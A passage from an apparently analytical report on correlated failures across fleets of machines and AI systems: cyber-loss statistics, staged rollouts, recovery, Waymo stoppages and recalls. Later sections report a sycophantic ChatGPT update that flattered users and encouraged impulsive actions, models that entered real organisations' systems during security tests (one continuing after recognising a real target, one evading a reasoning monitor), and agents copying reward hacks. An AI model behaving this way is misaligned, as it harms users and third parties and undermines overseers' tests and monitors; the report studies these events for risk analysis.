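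Estimates of future catastrophes vary even more. Eling and two colleagues used a method from disaster economics to compare six extreme scenarios, with losses ranging from $0.7 billion to $35 billion. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The economic impact of extreme cyber risks* describes these scenarios as generally insurable but highly uncertain. The insurance market Lloyd's of London has published a scenario costing $3.5 trillion over five years, 100 times the largest of those losses.

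### Measured tails for cyber losses

Most attempts to measure a tail exponent for computer-related losses use data breaches, because many American states require companies to disclose them. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, counted the personal identities lost in each breach and found an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for organisations of every type and size. Their explanation resembles the argument about fleet sizes. The sizes of organisations follow Zipf's law, with an exponent of about 1, and the largest possible breach grows in proportion to an organisation's size raised to the power of 1.3. Together these give an exponent of 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.77.

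*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) found that the tail exponent for breach sizes had fallen from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which means a much heavier tail, but it also estimated an upper limit of about 200 million records per breach. In 2017 Yahoo disclosed that a breach in 2013 had affected all 3 billion of its accounts. The largest breach of the period had therefore already happened when the curve was fitted, but it was missing from the data because Yahoo had not yet disclosed it.

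*Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), by Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, used a different distribution for breach sizes, the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), which reviews both approaches, counts the lognormal as heavy-tailed too. But a lognormal always has a finite mean, and its tail eventually falls faster than that of any power law. A lognormal and a power law can look almost identical over the range of the data and still give very different odds for a breach a hundred times larger.

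Other researchers have measured financial losses. Eling and Wirfs (2019) used operational losses, including those from technical failures and failed internal processes as well as attacks, and Chen and Wang's range of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses draws on this work. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, started with 132,126 events but had to discard about 97% of them, mostly because they had no loss figure. Their exponents were mostly below 0.5. They found that typical losses rose over time, whereas Eling and Wirfs had found that they fell.

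The newest fit comes closest to measuring fleet-wide failures. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used an AI model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with at least two victims, including the CrowdStrike outage. They measured the size of each event by its number of victims, not by the loss. A check of 300 claims that the model had assigned to such events found that four were assigned wrongly.

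| Study | What it measured | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | identities lost per breach | 0.7 |
| Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette | records lost per breach | 0.57 in 2007, 0.37 in 2015, with an upper limit |
| Edwards and colleagues | records lost per breach | none, lognormal |
| Eling and Wirfs | money per event | 0.6–0.7 |
| Malavasi and colleagues | money per event | mostly below 0.5 |
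| Henderson and colleagues | victims per multi-victim event | 0.74 |

(Henderson and colleagues publish the density exponent, 1.74.)

All the power-law fits have exponents below 1, which implies an infinite mean. Their agreement is some evidence of a very heavy tail, but it is weaker than it looks because the studies share many biases, and because a lognormal fitted Henderson and colleagues' data slightly better than a power law, though not by enough to tell the two apart. Nobody appears to have published a comparable fit for AI incidents.

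Breaches and attacks are also an imperfect substitute for accidents. A breach is measured by the size of the stolen database, which may have little to do with the harm. Attackers choose their victims and adapt when defenders respond, whereas a faulty update reaches whoever is connected. The CrowdStrike outage is the only accident among Johansmeyer's 24 events. In Malavasi and colleagues' data, the two categories closest to accidents, mistakes in configuring systems and mistakes in processing transactions, contain 57 and 39 of the 3,792 events. The 39 processing errors had the highest average loss of any category, $86 million, compared with $25 million for malicious data breaches. Their median loss was only $2.6 million, so a few very large losses must account for most of that average.

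### Too few events to measure the tail

The usual way to estimate a tail exponent is the Hill estimator. Choose a cutoff u, take the k losses above it, and calculate

estimated α = k ÷ [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)]

where x₁ to x_k are the losses. Three losses of 2, 4 and 8 times the cutoff have logarithms that add up to 4.16, so the estimate is 3 ÷ 4.16, or 0.72. If the losses are independent and really follow a power law, the standard error is about α/√k.

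With 20 events and an estimated tail exponent of 1, the standard error is 0.22 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 1.44. That range is too wide to show whether the mean is finite. About one event in 48 would be at least a thousand times the cutoff if the exponent were 0.56, compared with about one in 21,000 if it were 1.44, so the odds of a disaster on that scale are uncertain by a factor of more than 400.

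Real data add the problem of where to put the cutoff. Applying the formula to Johansmeyer's inflation-adjusted losses gives:

| Cutoff | Events above it | Estimated α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 billion | 24 | 0.50 | 0.30–0.69 |
| $5.2 billion | 10 | 0.61 | 0.23–1.00 |
| $18.1 billion | 5 | 1.15 | 0.14–2.17 |

The mean looks clearly infinite when all 24 events are used, but the largest five, which should describe the extreme tail best, are compatible with almost anything, including a finite mean. The intervals also treat each loss as exact, although many are guesses.

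Narrowing the interval around an estimate of 1 to between 0.9 and 1.1 would take about 384 events. Johansmeyer found 24 in 27 years. At that rate, collecting 384 would take over 400 years, and the technology would change in that time.

Henderson and colleagues compensate for the shortage by including small events and assuming that large ones follow the same curve. They estimate that an event ten times as large as the biggest of 2020–24 happens every 28 years on average. They count nine past events of roughly that size in 28 years, most of them before 2005. That count assumes the biggest recent event cost $1 billion, and a higher cost would reduce it. For an event a hundred times as large as the biggest recent one, which they put at up to $200 billion, their average estimate is once every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years.

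## Staged rollouts, containment and recovery

The record of extreme losses is too short to show how often one fault will disable a whole fleet, but a forecaster can examine how the operator releases changes, contains failures and repairs machines. The operator can lower the exposure ceiling by using staged rollouts and internal divisions, so that fewer units can fail together, and by limiting what a component may do, so that each failed unit does less harm.

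Engineers use "blast radius" to mean the share of a fleet, or of its users, that one fault can reach. A faulty file that CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to 1% of them first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. At the same cost per computer, the widely quoted loss of $5.4 billion would have been $54 million.

### What a first wave can catch

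In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small part of the fleet first, and to the rest only if no problem appears. According to Cybersecurity Dive, engineers call the early steps "dogfooding", which means trying a product inside the company, and "canary deployment", which means releasing it to a few customers before the rest. Later waves, often called rings, are larger. Between waves, monitoring software can look for unusual numbers of crashes and stop the release or restore the previous version automatically.

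Suppose that a fault shows itself with probability q on each machine during the trial, independently of the other machines. With n machines in the first wave,

chance of catching the fault = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If an update crashes every machine that loads it, q is 1 and a single test machine is enough. Rarer failures need a bigger first wave:

| Probability q that the fault shows on one machine | Caught by a wave of 10 | Caught by a wave of 1,000 | Caught by a wave of 100,000 | Failures if 8.5 million machines get the update |
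|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8.5 million |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 85,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | 8,500 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% | about 9 |

The faults most likely to get through the first wave are also the ones that would disable the fewest machines. Suppose a fault disables each machine with probability q, and the first wave covers n of the fleet's N machines. The average number that fail after the first wave is (1 − q)^n × qN, the chance of missing the fault times the number it would then affect. This is largest when q is about 1/n, where it is about N ÷ (2.7 × n). For a first wave of 1,000 and a fleet of 8.5 million, that maximum is about 3,100 machines, or less than 0.04% of the fleet.

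This reassuring result depends on q staying the same after the trial. A leap-day fault has q = 0 on every machine until 29 February and close to 1 on that day, so a trial in January would miss it even if it included the whole fleet. A trial can also miss a fault that appears only under unusual load. Adding machines to the trial doesn't help if they all run under the same ordinary conditions. The operator has to change the conditions, for example by setting the clock forward or simulating heavy traffic on the newest hardware.

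Staged rollouts therefore remove most faults that cause failures immediately, but leave those that do so only after a shared trigger. This makes fleet-wide failures rarer, but the worst one can be as severe as before.

The CrowdStrike outage involved both kinds of release. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* says that new sensor versions already went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The version with the latent fault presumably passed through these stages in early 2024 without trouble, because the rules then in use could not trigger the fault. CrowdStrike did not release the rule files in stages. On affected computers, the July file had a q close to 1. Delta Air Lines later alleged in court that a test on a single computer would have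 revealed the problem.

Even without separate waves, a slower release would have helped. If CrowdStrike had spread the file evenly over 24 hours and still withdrawn it after 78 minutes, it would have reached about 460,000 of the 8.5 million computers, or 5%. Spread over a week, it would have reached about 66,000. In VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*, an executive at Telesign argues that even a staged rollout and a fast rollback cannot keep up with the risks of modern infrastructure. The outage is poor evidence for this, since CrowdStrike rolled back quickly but had not staged the release.

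### Cells, rollbacks and limits

Operators can contain a fault that is already everywhere by dividing a service into cells, each with its own servers and share of the users. If there are 20 equal cells and a failure stays in one, it reaches 5% of users. Suppose the barriers between cells fail one time in ten, and the failure then reaches everybody. The average share of users affected is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%, or 14.5%, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the cases in which the barriers fail.

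Two failures in Microsoft's cloud occurred within two months of each other, and only the first was contained. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an incident on 29 September in which an update cleared stored data at a busy time of day, and traffic to an internal service that supplied account information for AI models rose to about 20 times its normal level. The incident lasted almost six hours but stayed within one region, centred on Sweden. In the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November, the regional divisions failed to stop the cascade. Cells also do not help when the trigger reaches each of them separately, as when a particular date sets off a bug.

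Rolling back a change works best when the change is recent. The Microsoft 365 fault was more than three months old when it caused the outage, and even feature flags, which turn code on or off without a new release, could not quickly remove it. Engineers had to write another update to restore the old behaviour, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*.

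Limits on what a component can do reduce the damage from a fault even if nobody has found it. Knight Capital's account limit would have done this if anyone had connected it to the router. For security software, the most important limit is keeping it out of the Windows kernel. A fault like CrowdStrike's could then still reach millions of computers, but most would keep working, with less protection against attack.

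### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the immediate fault within a week. According to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the company added the missing check on 25 July 2024, began sending it to older sensor versions, and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Overhauls Testing and Rollout Procedures to Avoid System Crashes* reports testimony to Congress that the company now sends rule files to successively larger rings of computers. Plushcap's *One Year Later*, a summary of CrowdStrike's own 2025 review, adds that the sensor can now detect that it is in a crash loop and recover, and that customers have more control over updates.

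Microsoft and its security partners adopted a rule that all updates to security products must be gradual, use deployment rings and include monitoring. Moving the products out of the kernel has taken much longer. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (June 2025), Microsoft promised selected partners a private preview of the necessary platform the following month. The platform became generally available on 17 November 2026. In *What's next* (2026), Microsoft expects CrowdStrike's Falcon to support it in the first quarter of 2027, and a CrowdStrike executive says it will "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already have. Part of Falcon will therefore probably stay in the kernel, where a fault could still crash the whole computer.

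The best evidence that these reforms work would be a count of the faulty updates that the early waves stopped, with the number of machines each had reached. The companies' accounts mostly list measures instead of results. A long period without another outage would be weak evidence, because even if CrowdStrike had such an accident once every ten years on average, it would have a 79% chance of having none between July 2024 and December 2026.

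Microsoft's cloud service provides some more direct but mixed evidence. The update that caused the Microsoft 365 outage went through a staged rollout, which worked as designed but could not catch a fault that appeared only under unusual load.

On 30 September 2026, staging failed to keep Microsoft's network gateway updates gradual. A temporary restriction had paused many of the updates, and when it expired, a large number resumed within a short period. The restarting gateways all requested their settings from shared regional services, which an earlier change had slowed, and the requests overwhelmed those services in more than 30 regions.

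Some of the gateways worked in redundant pairs, and Microsoft's system updated one gateway in each pair at a time. It marked the first as healthy before that gateway had recovered its settings, and then restarted the second, so some customers lost both. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, these gateways automatically returned to the last settings known to work, and the connections came back. Automatic recovery limited the damage, but the incident shows that staged rollouts also depend on software, and faults in that software can make many small steps happen at once.

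### The outages of November 2026

Waiting between waves is safer only if the old version is safe to keep running. A security update usually fixes a weakness that attackers can exploit, so machines stay exposed while it is being tested. In 2026, AI models that find such weaknesses made this conflict much worse. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. The Stack's *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life* (2026) reported in September that Microsoft had already released more fixes that year than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

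Several large American systems then failed within about a week. The Microsoft 365 outage began on 12 November. On 13 November the FAA stopped flights from taking off nationwide. In the following days customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had trouble using their accounts, Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay failed, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, lost an internal network for classified communications.

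Officials denied that the outages were attacks or had a common cause. In ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, calls them "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, also said their causes differed. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, blamed new technology on top of very old computer systems.

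The link to AI comes from less official accounts. Stanciuc cites a *Washington Sun* report, based on three unnamed people, that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had overwhelmed their systems. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked botched fixes to the NSA and bank outages.

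This explanation is plausible for the banks and the NSA, but doesn't fit every case. The FAA's trouble began when workers at a site in Arkansas replaced copper wire with fibre-optic cable, which flooded an older system with data. Chase blamed a "software bug" and Apple an "internal update", either of which could have been a bad security fix or something else. Only Microsoft's outage has a detailed public explanation. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything".

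The officials and the sources who blame the rush to patch could both be right. Suppose that one security fix in 10,000 causes a serious outage at a large organisation. With 170 fixes a month, an organisation has a 1.7% chance of an outage that month, and with 1,400 it has a 13% chance. Among 100 such organisations, the number expected to have an outage each month rises from about 2 to 13. Each outage would have its own technical cause, but a forecaster who assumed the old rate would predict far too few. The real increase could be smaller, because companies test many fixes together, or larger, because hurried staff test each one less.

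Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff deal with flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. Experts disagree about whether organisations could have avoided the outages. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, blames poor implementation, because the person who approves a fix sees a recommendation but not the systems it will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the outages a necessary phase that should ease once the underlying flaws are gone, and compares an outage to closing a cracked bridge for repairs before it collapses.

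Waiting to apply fixes is dangerous. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, says that the time between a weakness being disclosed and attackers' first confirmed use of it has fallen from 10 months to 3 hours in five years, while organisations take an average of 243 days to apply a fix. In January 2003, the bank where Healey worked cut itself off from the internet for a week to deal with the SQL Slammer worm. Johansmeyer estimates that such worms caused over $250 billion in damage, in 2025 dollars, between 1999 and 2004.

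However, three hours is the time until the first attack anywhere, and most organisations will not be among the first victims. A fault that crashes a machine on loading also appears within minutes, so a ten-minute trial would catch it and hardly delay the fix. Urgency is a good reason to skip a week of observation, but not to send an untested file to a whole fleet at once. The decision is harder when faults take days to appear, because the operator has to weigh the chance of an outage against the chance of an attack during the wait.

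### Recovery capacity

Recovery capacity is the people, tools and fallback procedures available to restore failed systems or do without them. It affects severity because the harm from an outage depends on how long it lasts. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, but Delta Air Lines did not return to normal until 25 July, six days later.

Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that its staff had to restart about 40,000 servers by hand. Suppose that each took 15 minutes and Delta had 200 technicians. They could repair 800 servers an hour and would finish in 50 hours, so the average server would be down for 25 hours, for a total of a million server-hours. With only 4,000 crashed servers they would finish in five hours, with a total of 10,000 server-hours. In general, if N machines crash together and technicians repair m an hour,

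total machine-hours lost ≈ N² ÷ (2m)

Ten times as many failures cause a hundred times as much downtime if the number of technicians stays the same. This can make the tail of losses heavier. If fleet sizes follow a power law with exponent a and losses grow with the square of fleet size, the exponent of the losses is a/2. The effect is weaker when each organisation employs technicians in proportion to its machines, but outside contractors cannot help everyone in the same week.

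Repaired machines may then face a backlog. Suppose that a system normally uses a fraction u of its capacity and that work keeps arriving while it is down. Once it restarts, only the spare capacity can reduce the backlog, so

time to clear the backlog = length of outage × u ÷ (1 − u)

After a 12-hour outage, a system that normally runs at 50% of capacity needs another 12 hours to catch up. At 80% it needs two days, and at 95% more than nine days. If the outage creates extra work, the backlog may never clear without intervention. Users and programs create extra work when they keep retrying, so Microsoft advises customers to make their programs wait longer after each failed attempt.

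In the Microsoft 365 outage, waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted. An automatic repair system helped prolong the September failure centred on Sweden by restarting any server that failed a check of whether it could reach a database. The restarts left fewer servers to handle the same requests, and those servers then failed the check too. Service recovered within 18 minutes after engineers changed the check.

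Delta's slow recovery followed a similar pattern. Its crew-tracking program was running again by about 11 a.m. on the day of the outage, but it could not keep up with the number of changes. Pilots and cabin crew were in the wrong cities. Some got to a gate but reached the legal limit on their working hours while waiting for colleagues. Delta then cancelled the flight, which left more crews and aircraft out of place for the next day. It cancelled over 7,000 flights in five days and estimated the cost at about $550 million. American Airlines had largely recovered by the first evening, and United took three days.

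Delta also said 60% of its most important systems, including backups, ran on Windows, so many of the backups were vulnerable to the same failure. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's outdated technology. CrowdStrike also said Delta had declined its offers of help, which Delta says came too late. All three companies had money or reputation at stake. The crew-tracking backlog is still the most convincing explanation for why the disruption lasted so long, since the backlog continued for days after the crew-tracking program was back online.

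Microsoft has since tried to reduce the need for manual repair. It says its Quick Machine Recovery sends fixes remotely to computers that cannot start. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Point-in-Time Restore for Windows 11* (2026) describes another tool, which returns a computer to an earlier state after a bad update. Such tools should let an organisation repair more machines per hour, but they cannot clear a backlog like Delta's.

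Working without computers depends on skills that people lose when they stop using them. If a hospital replaces 10% of its staff each year and gave up paper records ten years ago, only about 35% of its staff have ever used them there. After 20 years, the figure is 12%. Reliable software makes this worse because staff get no practice during years without an outage. Regular drills can preserve the skills, but each drill takes working time and, in a hospital, may delay treatment.

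## AI systems that have failed across a whole fleet

Fleet-wide failures have already happened in AI-driven cars and chat services, though each one on record has done little harm. In the clearest example, Waymo's driverless taxis failed during a power cut in San Francisco, partly because they sent requests for help faster than the company's staff could answer.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo cars stopped at or in the middle of intersections.

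Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, had described almost this event 17 months earlier. *Cyber-Hurricanes and Automotive Software* (2024), which he published the day after the CrowdStrike outage, lists ways one cause could disable many cars at once, including a city-wide power cut that leaves a whole fleet of self-driving cars unable to handle dark traffic lights.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that they should proceed, and the blackout produced so many requests that the staff fell behind. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller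 outages.

On an ordinary day, requests for help come from unrelated situations, so a small team can serve a large fleet. Suppose the team can answer 100 requests a minute. If 90 arrive each minute, hardly any cars wait. If 150 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 50 a minute, and after an hour a car that requests help will wait half an hour. This staffing relies on the same assumption as the nuclear forecasts, that separate units run into trouble independently.

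*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Fire engines and buses got stuck behind the cars. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-services hotline 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. The failure therefore partly spread from car to car. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo admitted to a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

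Waymo ended the disruption by suspending the service, telling its cars to pull over and park, and returning them to depots in waves. It announced that it would resume at 7 p.m. on Sunday, more than 28 hours after the blackout began, according to Lightsource. It then updated the whole fleet with information about power cuts, so that cars would cross intersections with dead traffic lights more decisively.

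For a forecaster, the episode was a common-mode failure, because every Waymo car depended on the same confirmation rule and the same staff, and the blackout triggered the rule across the city within hours. Fortune reports that Koopman afterwards called it a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software, which is a fair description of what Waymo had to repair.

### Recalls of the driverless fleet

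Since then, Waymo's recalls have covered thousands of cars at a time, because the cars run the same driving software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026) puts the number recalled at 3,791. All of them had an interim update by 20 April, before Waymo filed the recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall, in December 2025, which concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing.

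Closed freeway lanes have been the most persistent problem. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026), because they might drive into construction zones at speed. The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 such incidents from the recall report: one in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May.

Twelve of the 13 entries therefore happened on two days. All 3,871 cars had the fault, but only a confusing road closure triggered it, and several cars could reach the same closure on the same day. This pattern falls between the 737 MAX, where accidents came one at a time, and the San Francisco blackout. Clusters will tend to grow with the fleet, because their size depends on how many cars pass one site.

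Waymo began installing corrected software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed lanes eight more times. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated the software again on 6 November, and that three days later three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

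California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering what appears to be its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One recall concerns the closed lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn's 11 closed-lane incidents. At the end of November, it was still working on one of the remedies.

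The repeated repairs suggest that T, the time a fault stays in use, could be long for this kind of fault. AECL could eliminate the error in the Therac-25's counter by storing a fixed value. "Recognise a closed lane" is a much vaguer requirement because road crews can close a lane in many ways, so a repair that works at the sites where cars went wrong in spring may not work at those they meet in autumn. The autumn incidents may also have had a new cause. Either way, only taking the cars off the freeway reliably stopped the incidents.

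Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is true, the fleet could still be exposed to a rare failure of many cars at once.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so an update can change its behaviour for users everywhere within a day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, that was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please the user. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

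The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

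OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update had generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results with those from the old one. The users seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts.

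A larger trial would not have helped. The usual calculation for a staged rollout assumes that someone will recognise a failure in the first wave. Here, users may have given the failure a thumbs-up, so a trial ten times as large would only have made OpenAI more confident. The ratings had helped to cause the fault and then to hide it, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file passed one test after another because of the same wildcard.

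By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them would have used the faulty version. OpenAI gives no estimate of the harm, and nobody could easily make one. If the update had led one user in a million to make a seriously harmful decision, up to 500 people around the world would have done so. Hardly any of their cases would have been traced to the update. An absence of recorded harm is therefore weaker evidence that no harm occurred here than it is for Waymo, whose stalled cars are easy for other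 drivers to see.

### Security tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several developers found that their models had entered the computers of real organisations during security tests. OpenAI was the first to disclose this, on 21 July. It said its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests.

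Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In such tests, a model has to find hidden information on a simulated network. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. In six runs, models entered the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious intrusion, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that a model had published online ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations that Anthropic could contact had not noticed the intrusions.

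Anthropic stopped all its security tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious runs. It later found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. Anthropic wrote in a second report in September that a wider search of about 481 million records had found no others as severe.

The competing companies that disclosed similar incidents shared a supplier, so the similarity may not mean that their models share a dangerous tendency. The four incidents at Anthropic all happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that examines new models for security risks. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for an intrusion by one of its models, CTV News reports, and OpenAI blamed one for an incident separate from the one at Hugging Face. Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May during an Irregular test (Kerns,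 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that happened to match a real web address, and in a handful of runs models targeted the real site. One scenario cannot explain all the incidents, because Anthropic's first three came from three different scenarios. All three had an open internet connection. Other clients may also have been affected, but Irregular declined to tell The Record whether any were (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

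The incidents in Irregular's tests had the shared cause that defines a common-mode failure, but it was in the test environment, not in the models. If the tests had been sealed off from the internet, the incidents would probably not have happened at any of the four companies. The Hugging Face intrusion would still have happened, because OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown weakness. So would an incident reported by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that testers in that case had deliberately given the company's Mythos 5 model internet access. These two cases resemble the others because developers and testers were all giving capable models difficult security tasks, so they are poor evidence of a common-mode failure.

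The models' behaviour also contributed to the incidents, and it varied. One of Anthropic's models recognised that its target was a real company and continued anyway. Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence against this. A third model stopped once it realised that its target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By September it had changed its mind and also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, so classifying these events simply as accidents is debatable.

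One of Anthropic's findings resembles the backup problem on Ariane 5. The company tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to the same conclusion, that nothing was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a product that completed ten million similar tasks a day would have over 400 such failures. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything, and says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked it. Those are good reasons not to apply the rate directly to ordinary use, but they also mean that the whole fleet's safety depends on safeguards that every copy shares.

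### Shared failures, small recorded harm

| | Waymo in the blackout | Waymo in closed lanes | ChatGPT update | Tests built by Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Waymo's cars in San Francisco | 3,871 cars in June 2026, 4,488 in November | one model, on a service with 500 million weekly users | models from at least four companies |
| Same fault? | yes, reliance on remote confirmation | yes, poor recognition of closed lanes | yes | yes, in the test environment |
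| Same trigger? | yes, dark traffic lights | only for cars that met a confusing closure | yes, ordinary conversations | rarely, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs |
| Same moment? | yes, within hours | no, but in clusters | nearly, over about five days | no, spread over months |
| Duration | over 28 hours until service resumed | April to November 2026, with a pause in summer | about five days | at least January to July 2026 |
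| Recorded harm | nearly 1,600 stoppages, some blocking emergency vehicles | no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents | no figure | several organisations' systems entered |
| What ended it | suspending the service | taking the cars off freeways | restoring the earlier version | stopping the tests |

No deaths appear in the table or in the latest cases, from November 2026. The harm stayed small for different reasons in each column, and some of those reasons could easily not hold next time. A stalled car blocks traffic, but a fault that kept the same cars from braking would be far worse. If all 4,488 Waymo cars crashed on one day and killed two people each, almost 9,000 people would die. Nothing in Waymo's record suggests such a fault, but enough cars run the same software for one to cause that many deaths.

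### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, can also fail together because they copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

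Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade code that merely produced the expected answer and required agents to report any problem they could not complete as specified. Agents that broke this rule counted as cheating. In some experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, with labels showing whether the automatic check had accepted each one.

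| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only one of 172 cheats, so catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. Agents also cheated with no example to follow. When Vaid told single agents in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

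To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, or by about 40% a round. Across the experiment, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

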